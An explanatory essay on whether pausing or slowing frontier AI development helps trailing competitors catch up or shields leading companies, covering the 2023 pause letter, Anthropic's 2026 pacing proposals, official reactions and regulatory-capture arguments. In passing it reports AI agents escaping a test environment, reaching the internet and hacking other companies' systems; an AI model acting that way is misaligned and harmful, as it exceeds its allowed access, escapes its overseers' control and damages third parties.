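# Does an AI pause help those behind catch up or protect those ahead?

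## What AI halts are and who is ahead

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the companies building the most advanced AI to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Within days President Donald Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

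Calls to stop or slow AI go back several years, and critics have often suspected the people behind them of seeking a competitive advantage. A halt is any deliberate stop or slowing of AI development. It can be a pause, which is temporary; a moratorium, which is a stop imposed by law or agreement, often with no fixed end; or a slowdown, in which work continues at a lower rate. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Leaders are the companies or states at the frontier, and followers are those behind it but still competing. Most of the disagreement over halts is about how they would change the gap between leaders and followers.

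### What a halt can stop

Companies build a frontier model in several stages, and a halt can apply to any of them. They need data and compute. "Compute" refers both to the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models and to the amount of calculation these do. A large training run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers that determines what the model produces from a given input. In the early phase of training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and has it predict each next fragment. After each prediction, the program shifts the parameters slightly to make the right answer likelier. Later, the developers set the model tasks, such as writing working software, and strengthen the patterns that lead to success.

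Engineers also test new methods in small experiments, and a better method gets more ability out of the same chips. AI now does much of this work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If AI systems took over designing their successors, each generation might arrive faster than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and fear of it motivates most of the 2026 proposals.

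After training a model, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and for misalignment, meaning behaviour its makers did not intend, and then releases it. The leading American companies mostly keep the trained parameters of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Other developers publish theirs, which makes the models open-weight. Anyone with the hardware can then run or modify them, and no one can recall the copies.

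A government that wanted a halt could therefore ration chips, forbid training runs above some size, restrict certain kinds of research or block releases. The United States has already blocked releases. In June 2026, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export controls, the laws that limit sales of sensitive technology abroad, because no law specific to AI safety existed (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

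Which stage a halt restricts matters a great deal to competitors. A company barred from releasing a model loses sales, but its engineers can still use the model in-house to help build the next one. If the halt instead bars large training runs, the company can continue its research and may emerge with better methods. Research is probably the hardest stage to police, since a new idea leaves far less evidence than a data centre. None of these measures affects open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

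### Who is ahead in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic probably in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which is critical of Amodei, already described Anthropic in September as "currently winning that AI race". The United States leads China by some months. China's strength is in open-weight models. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted a JPMorgan analysis that put this summer's Chinese releases close to the American frontier but still behind it in capability. Public rankings are only a rough guide, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

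### What the proposals asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No leading laboratory stopped. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the idea had "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people very effectively, so there was little misbehaviour to study.

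Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a more conditional arrangement, in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A pause would start only if a model failed a test, and other developers would then join it.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause frontier development, the first frontier laboratory to do so explicitly, according to Axios. Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, argued that everyone would be safer if developers had "the option to slow or temporarily pause", but did not ask anyone to use it yet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, they wanted laboratories to be able to verify that rivals around the world had really stopped or slowed, so that nobody could use the agreement to get ahead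 in secret. They warned that without such verification, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. That week OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments should set the rules, and that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace.

The mood in the industry changed after 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories asked the US government to support an international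 effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later, with an outside party to back it.

Amodei's September essay went further, in that he wanted the slowing to begin. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. His plan has three steps:

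- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
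- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It is still a halt in the broad sense, because it is meant to make capabilities improve more slowly than they otherwise would. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also claimed that a coordinated strategy would gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To protect that lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Garekar reports that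 Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

The White House responded with a milder measure. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the government was considering whether to give these commitments legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that description the Accord is not a halt, though it overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, as Amodei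 later pointed out.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The proposed law would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. Anthropic took some first steps on its own, including delaying its next model. In the essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that the technology can be built safely. This is in slight tension with his company's position in June, when Clark and Favaro wanted a temporary pause to be at least available. One can want an option and oppose using it, but the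 company's emphasis had clearly moved from stopping AI development to slowing it.

Only the 2023 letter, of these proposals, asked laboratories to stop training immediately. In 2026, people often still argue as if a full stop were being proposed, but an objection that is sound against a full stop may be weak against a speed limit or a team of resident inspectors.

### Two charges, each about motive or effect

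Critics argue either that a halt helps followers by giving them time to close the gap (the catch-up charge), or that it protects leaders by stopping others from reaching or passing them (the lock-in charge).

Either charge can be about motive (why someone proposes a halt) or effect (who would gain from it). Trump was talking about motive when he attributed the warnings about AI to unidentified "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was talking about effect when he said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Bessent's claim does not depend on whether the people who want a pause are sincere. The same is true of Leavy's claim in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), since a plan can help a rival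 even if its author doesn't intend it to.

People's motives for supporting a rule are weak evidence of its effects, and vice versa, even though those who stand to gain from a rule have an obvious reason to want it. An executive with real fears may propose rules that his own company can easily afford to meet and a start-up cannot. A follower may support a halt in the hope of catching up, but end up no closer because the halt restricts it as much as everyone else. Karpf treats motives and effects separately, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine while still objecting to an industry that polices itself.

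Motive and effect also require different evidence. To judge the motive behind a proposed halt, it helps to know what its proposers said before they had a lead to protect, what they would lose under it, and whether they would accept a version that hurt their own position. That reveals little about the effect. Who gains from a halt depends on which stage of development it stops, whom it binds, whether anyone can enforce it, and how quickly each competitor would have advanced without it. A proposer can be honestly mistaken about any of these.

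A halt can also affect the race between companies differently from the race between countries. Suppose a rule slowed every American laboratory but no Chinese one. It might keep Anthropic ahead of its smaller American rivals while Chinese companies gained on all of them. In that case, the charge that a halt locks in the leaders would be true of the companies, and the charge that it helps others catch up would be true of the countries. Amodei's September plan is harder to judge because its measures could have opposite effects. Slower progress in American laboratories would, by itself, tend to shrink the American lead over China, which fits Trump's complaint, while tighter chip controls would tend to widen it, which fits Beijing's. Which effect would be larger is an empirical question, and knowing what Amodei wants would not answer it.

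## The charge that a halt helps those behind catch up

People who make the catch-up charge rarely set it out in full. Pieced together from their remarks, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leader's advantage is time. A follower needs some number of months to reach the level the leader has now, and that number is the leader's time lead.
2. A halt spends this time, because the leader stands still while the months go by.
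3. Followers do not stop, or they stop later.
4. So the follower gains on the leader, and overtakes it if the halt lasts long enough.

Suppose a leader who is eight months ahead stops for six months while the follower continues at its old pace. The lead falls to two months. If the follower also stops, but only for five months, the lead falls to seven months. The lead shrinks by the difference between the two stoppages, so the follower gets in front only if that difference exceeds the original lead. In this simplified example, a halt of equal length for both sides leaves the time lead unchanged, so the charge depends mostly on premise 3.

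Most speakers lean on one premise and take the others for granted. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent stated premise 3 when he said the Chinese won't pause. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, relied on it too. He thought that year's call for a pause made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). So one can believe premise 3 and still be very worried about AI. President Trump's wish to keep the American lead rests on premise 1. Hardly anyone argues for premise 2, though it isn't obvious, since a laboratory that has stopped its large training runs may still be doing research.

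The charge also mixes a claim about motive, that a follower asks for a halt in order to catch up, with a claim about effect, that followers will catch a leader who halts, no matter who proposed the halt. Only the claim about motive requires a follower who is asking for one. Elon Musk, in 2023, is the best-known follower suspected of this motive. American officials talking about China in 2026 are mostly making the claim about effect.

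### Elon Musk and the 2023 letter

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and became one of its loudest critics. According to Verdict, he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on 22 March 2023. The letter made the news on 29 March, when *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) named Musk first among the signatories. Musk had also given money to the institute.

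Musk was setting up an AI company at the same time. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, cite a Nevada state filing showing that Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated X.AI in March 2023. OpenAI, Musk's opponent in a long legal fight, also says its competitor started that month. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, Musk founded the company several weeks before he signed the letter. If Verdict's date for the signature is right, the gap was at most three weeks.

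In April the Financial Times reported that Musk was talking to investors in his other companies about funding an AI start-up, and that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for it. He publicly announced xAI on 12 July, with a team of twelve men, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI unit DeepMind. Two days later he said the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). All of this happened within four months of the letter, during the six months when its signatories wanted the leading laboratories to pause.

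By mid-April, Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Elon Musk launches an AI company to rival OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023) had already raised the possibility that Musk wanted "a buffer for his new company to catch up", though the writer added that nobody would ever know. The most prominent critic was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a former member of OpenAI's board. Hoffman told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance at signing a six month pause" while trying to accelerate one's own effort. This is milder than the usual charge, because Hoffman objected to the inconsistency and left others to infer that the pause was meant to gain time.

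Musk explained himself at the VivaTech conference in France in June 2023. According to Mollman, he said, "I didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and added that he had wanted to state his view for the record. He later repeated this, calling the letter "futile", according to Benzinga. If he was telling the truth, he cannot have been counting on OpenAI to sit idle for six months. But he gave this explanation after the letter had failed, when he risked nothing by saying so, and it does not explain why he was building the kind of company he wanted others to restrain.

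The terms of the letter are better evidence than anything Musk said about it. Its signatories wanted to stop only training above the level of GPT-4. A start-up could have hired staff, bought chips and trained its first systems without going near that limit. Musk was therefore endorsing a rule that would have restricted OpenAI without restricting xAI in the short run, which is a real conflict of interest but does not prove intent. He had expressed deep reservations about AI before he had a company to protect, and more than a thousand other people signed the letter, most of whom had no AI start-up to promote. Every company trailing OpenAI stood to gain from the pause just as xAI did, including Inflection AI. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection but still criticised the pause, so knowing who would benefit from a halt is evidently a poor way to predict who will support it.

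No leading laboratory stopped, so xAI gained no time from the letter, and the case cannot show whether a pause would have let it catch up. A pause would have cut OpenAI's lead by six months at most.

Three years on, Musk's AI business is part of his rocket company, SpaceX. It works at or near the frontier, but behind the three leading companies. When Amodei published his plan in September 2026, Musk replied on social media that Amodei was "right", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Musk is again supporting a slowdown from behind, but there is less reason this time to suspect that he wants one in order to catch up. The proposal came from the company in front, and it would cover every frontier company, so Musk's would presumably have to follow the same rules.

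### American officials on losing the lead to China

Trump answered Amodei on Sunday 13 September 2026, the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI wins", he added, in a remark quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, and many others. He allowed that "we can put up guardrails", but thought the people raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won’t happen", according to Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*.

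"Whoever wins AI wins" adds to the premises above the premise that whoever arrives first takes the whole prize. Losing a few months of lead would normally be a drawback to weigh against a lower risk of disaster, but if the winner takes everything, hardly any gain in safety could justify it. Trump did not argue for this premise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model is not enough for military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Bauschard was writing against Amodei, who also thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous,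 but the questions apply equally to Trump.

House Speaker Mike Johnson stated the charge most directly. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", he said on CNN that same Sunday, as ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reported. He wanted the companies to meet members of Congress and work out "the right balance". On the Tuesday he told reporters that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. He also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

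Johnson's two statements are hard to reconcile. If an American laboratory slows down, a Chinese one gains the same ground whether Congress or the laboratory's own chief executive made the decision. Johnson may have expected only some companies to slow, leaving the others to keep the country ahead, or he may have thought a company could reverse its own decision faster than Congress could repeal a law. But if all the leading American companies slowed together, as Amodei was asking them to, the lead over China would be at risk with or without a moratorium. Johnson seems to object at least partly to government control, which is a separate argument from the one about China catching up.

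Bessent was warning about China well before Amodei's essay. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, at an event held by the news site Breitbart, he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away. ChinaTechNews reported these remarks in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) three days before Amodei published, so they are not a reply to the plan, though they share Trump's winner-takes-all view.

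After the essay, Bessent's position became more mixed. On 16 September he said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China at talks that weekend, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. In early October he criticised "alarmism" about AI but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, as International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported. This matters for premise 3 because, if Chinese laboratories will carry on regardless of what anyone offers, there is little point in talking to Beijing about restraint. By going to the talks, the administration acted as if negotiation might affect China's behaviour, at least at the margin. Johnson did the same when he said he was sure that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, needed to "make commitments to one another", though he rejected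 an international agency to regulate AI.

Bessent also told Congress that Chinese companies distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). To whatever extent that is true, slower American releases would slow the Chinese companies too.

In these statements, none of the three men said how large the American lead is or how long a halt would have to last for China to catch up. Without those two numbers, one can conclude that a one-sided halt would shrink the lead, but not that it would end the lead. The officials also measured the lead only in time. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which a slowdown in research would not by itself erase.

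The officials said little about a follower's motives. China did not propose Amodei's plan, and its state media attacked it. Trump came closest to accusing China of being behind the plan when he spoke of a conspiracy that benefits China, but a country can benefit from a proposal without being behind it. Apart from the conspiracy claim, the officials were predicting that a leader who halts will be caught, and many people who want restrictions on AI agree. Amy Kremer, a Republican campaigner against the rapid spread of data centres, responded to Johnson's interview by asking both for guardrails and for "making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

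### What supporters of a halt concede

Anthropic had conceded much of the charge three months before the officials made it. In Anthropic's June post *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. They added that cheating would be tempting because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips and data they need have many innocent uses.

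Favaro and Clark therefore accepted premises 1 and 2, and agreed that premise 3 would hold unless somebody acted to prevent it. They concluded that a useful halt needs several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Bessent treats the worry about the Chinese as the end of the discussion, while Favaro and Clark saw it as a reason to start work on verification. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar in September that slowing down works only for someone who believes the other side will slow down too.

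Anthropic also values the American lead for its own sake. In *2028*, published in May 2026, the company argued that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. One reason it gave for wanting this lead was safety. If Chinese labs were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to impose rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thought the United States could best hold safety talks with China from a position of strength.

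On this view, a lead is partly extra time that can be used for caution. A country that is 18 months ahead can spend six months on safety work and still be a year ahead, while a country that is three months ahead cannot. An early or one-sided halt might therefore use up the lead and leave no time for a later halt, when the models are more dangerous and the time would be more valuable. This seems to me a stronger form of the catch-up charge than anything the officials offered, because it is based on safety and does not depend on the winner taking everything. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same policies would help protect its commercial position.

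### Whether one laboratory should pause alone

Favaro and Clark thought that if one laboratory stopped by itself, it would "change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. Some critics of Anthropic consider this an excuse. They want a leading company to announce a pause of perhaps three months, put all its researchers on safety, let outsiders verify that it has stopped, and publicly ask its rivals to join. They argue that giving up revenue would make the company's warnings much more believable, that rivals who have said they favour a slowdown would find it awkward to carry on, and that governments might finally act. They also argue that three months is too short for anyone far behind to catch up.

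Whether pausing first would work depends largely on what rivals want. Axios described the laboratories as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped. In that case, pausing first helps competitors. But Anthropic stated that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A company that means this is in an assurance game, in which each player is willing to stop if it is confident that the others will. Pausing first can help there because it provides some of that confidence. If Anthropic and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who backed Amodei's call are sincere, the American laboratories may be closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. But one well-funded laboratory that prefers to race would be enough to prevent a joint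 pause.

The China argument has less force against a pause by one company than people tend to assume. If Anthropic alone paused, OpenAI and Google would keep advancing the American frontier, and the country's lead would shrink by however far Anthropic had been ahead of them. The loss would fall mainly on Anthropic, and whether it mattered to anyone else would depend on who took the lead. Favaro and Clark warned about the least cautious developers, but the next laboratory might be nearly as careful as Anthropic.

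A more serious objection is that a company can probably do this only once. If nobody follows, it has lost its position and much of its influence over what happens next. Amodei's second essay on pacing supports this objection. He describes a "race to the top" in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. He says this works better for a company in the lead, so a long pause would use up the lead that makes the example influential. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that safety requires Anthropic to stay in front, but the objection doesn't depend on his word, because companies copy a leader more readily than a firm that has dropped out.

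Two pauses in the summer of 2026 provided a partial test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Neither pause obviously damaged the company's standing. In mid-September, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Karpf still considered Anthropic to be winning the race. This is weak evidence against the idea that any laboratory that stops, however briefly, loses its place. Both companies stopped only part of their training, and they did so in the same summer, so neither fully stopped while its closest rival carried on as normal.

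Signs that one company's restraint caused another's are harder to find. Each company had an embarrassing incident, and some people in the industry credited the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Anthropic disclosed its pause after the fact, so no rival could have joined it. Nolan also noted that this kind of restraint was limited because both companies wanted to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a better model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

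That autumn, the White House Accord advocated something close to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already accepted on its own. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Both developments fit the hope that one company's example can move a government, although the summer's break-ins had given Washington its own reasons to act. But Trump's government took up the evaluators, which reduce a laboratory's lead very little, and rejected the part of the plan that would have delayed the laboratories.

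None of this tests the critics' proposal. A test would require a leading company to announce its pause in advance, tell its rivals exactly what would count as joining, and stay paused long enough to lose customers. The pauses of 2026 suggest that the first few weeks would be manageable, at least for a company with a comfortable lead, but they give no reason to expect that rivals would join before the losses became serious. A company that planned to resume after three months whatever happened would be risking less than its critics or investors tend to suppose.

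## The charge that a halt protects the leading companies

The lock-in charge rests on the suspicion that a leader that can safely stop for a few weeks might benefit even more from rules that make everyone stop. Beijing directs the charge at the United States, but the version aimed at companies comes mostly from Americans worried about domestic competition. They usually call it regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare.

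### Why a company might want to be regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give established firms control over who else may enter their market, which they cannot get in the market itself. The few firms each gain a lot from this control, while their many customers each lose a little, so the firms lobby harder. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, is a classic example. In 40 years it never approved a new major long-distance airline, or "trunk carrier", as The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out.

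Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal-mining firm alleged that the large companies and the miners' union had conspired to impose high union wages on the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and less labour, so high wages raised their costs less. For example, if the higher wage added $1 to the cost of a ton of coal at a mechanised mine and $3 at a mine that relied on manual labour, and the price of coal rose by $2, the mechanised mine would earn $1 more per ton and its rival would earn $1 less.

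In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such rules find public support, using the example of laws in parts of the United States that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, which the bootleggers could hardly have made. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, so finding that one supporter profits from a rule doesn't show that the others are lying or that the rule is bad. In AI, one person, such as Amodei, may have both moral and commercial motives.

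### How a halt could shut rivals out

An order to stop training does little by itself to protect the leading companies. Most of the danger to competition comes from the measures a government would need to run the halt, such as audits, permits and exemptions.

Audits are largely a fixed cost. If safety testing, reporting and outside inspection cost a developer $20 million a year, that is a thousandth of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. Mark Zuckerberg made the same point about social media in 2018, when Congress was considering regulating Facebook. According to Reason magazine, he said that a large company has the resources to follow more rules, which "just might be harder for a smaller company getting started".

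The delay in getting a licence can matter more than the fee. A leading company waiting for permission to release a model still earns money from its previous one, while a start-up in the same queue is spending its investors' cash. The licensing agency would also need expert advice, and many of the experts work at the leading laboratories or at non-profits close to them.

Limits on open-weight models would help the leaders even if they never stopped a rival from training anything, because free models hold down the price that OpenAI or Anthropic can charge. Any rule that required powerful models to have an off switch would forbid publishing their parameters, because a developer cannot recall published parameters and so could never obey a later order to suspend the model.

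Finally, a halt on new models normally leaves the old ones on sale, so the leader's best model earns money for longer because nobody can replace it with a better one. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have let OpenAI keep selling GPT-4, but it would also have let everyone else build models up to GPT-4's level. If the proposal had instead required official approval for any new model at that level, and exempted GPT-4 because it already existed, OpenAI could have been the only company with a model at that level until a rival's was approved.

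### The accusations from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI was the main target of this charge in 2023. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's terms in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, casting some AI executives as bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Both men invest in start-ups, so they had interests of their own. Econlib applied the theory to OpenAI more generally, arguing that a company under pressure to earn returns for shareholders will be tempted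 to seek them through regulation instead of costly innovation.

By 2025 critics were making this charge against Anthropic. When Amodei wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* warned that he would face less competition if he got his way. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

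Sacks was more specific in March 2026, when he said that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", in which companies would need the government's approval to release a model or to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he allowed that the company's reasons might be ideological and have little to do with shutting out competitors. His complaint is therefore about the effect of such a regime, and it would stand even if Amodei were sincere.

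In September, Sacks answered Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. In a post quoted by The Patriot Post, he accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel and told them to "stop pretending" that this required a suspension of antitrust law. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A company that slowed down without insisting on a framework would pass this test, but a sincere company might still fail it. If it thinks rivals would cheat on a voluntary slowdown, it has a good reason to want a framework, whether or not it also hopes to profit from one.

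Karpf criticises Anthropic from the opposite political direction, since he wants the government to regulate AI companies much more aggressively. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just had two profitable quarters, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He believes Amodei is worried, but "not worried enough to delay going public". This is fair evidence that Amodei is unwilling to delay the sale, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would help sell the shares. Investors who are paying for growth would not normally welcome hearing that the product should improve more slowly, unless they expected rivals to be held back too.

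Karpf also argues that Amodei wants to make the whole industry do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is close to what Salop and Scheffman described, because rivals would have to pay for changes that Anthropic has already made. But the cost to its main rivals is probably small. Within a day of the essay, according to The Patriot Post, Altman committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators, which he would probably not have done if it threatened OpenAI's position. Karpf expects the evaluators to be weak, because they would either earn the laboratories' salaries and lose their independence, or earn much less and soon apply for jobs there. Weak evaluators would do little to hold back a competitor, though they could still help Anthropic by making stricter regulation look unnecessary.

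Sacks and Karpf both doubt the independence of METR, the non-profit that Amodei suggested as an evaluator. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If that is right, METR could harm competition by going easy on Anthropic and being strict with everyone else. Neither critic gives an example of METR doing so.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the word "capture" is too kind to the companies. The industry doesn't need to capture the rules, he says, because big business created them and already controls them. Stigler similarly thought that industries often ask for the regulation they get. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares Carney's suspicion but draws a different conclusion, calling Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation and arguing that somebody other than Anthropic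 and OpenAI should design it.

The column in The Patriot Post, by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, gives the clearest account of who would lose. It names Meta, whose open models it puts about four months behind the best closed ones, "a gap that closes on its own unless Washington keeps it open". But the gap won't necessarily close on its own, because a company that improves at the same pace as the leader stays four months behind. The column also warns that start-ups cannot afford audits, but Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for them. Meta would have more to fear from a ban on publishing powerful models than from audits. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column after he asked it to pull the evidence together. The fact that Claude accused its own maker of campaigning for regulatory capture is no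 reason to trust the argument more.

### Rules that bind leaders and rules that burden entrants

Many of these critics switch between two kinds of rule, a halt and a licensing system, without saying so. A halt on training the most capable models restricts the companies that are about to train them, meaning the leaders and perhaps their nearest rivals. A licensing system restricts everyone who needs a licence, and costs newcomers the most relative to their size. OpenAI treated the two differently in 2023, when it asked for licensing of the most capable models but ignored the letter that called on it to stop training them.

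Miller makes this charge in *Anthropic Armageddon*, where he accuses Amodei of building a "protective moat". He argues that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small, unencumbered developers than from established laboratories. If so, a halt that applied only to frontier training runs would not restrict those developers and would give them more time. His objection holds against a licence that small developers would also need, or against a general halt on research.

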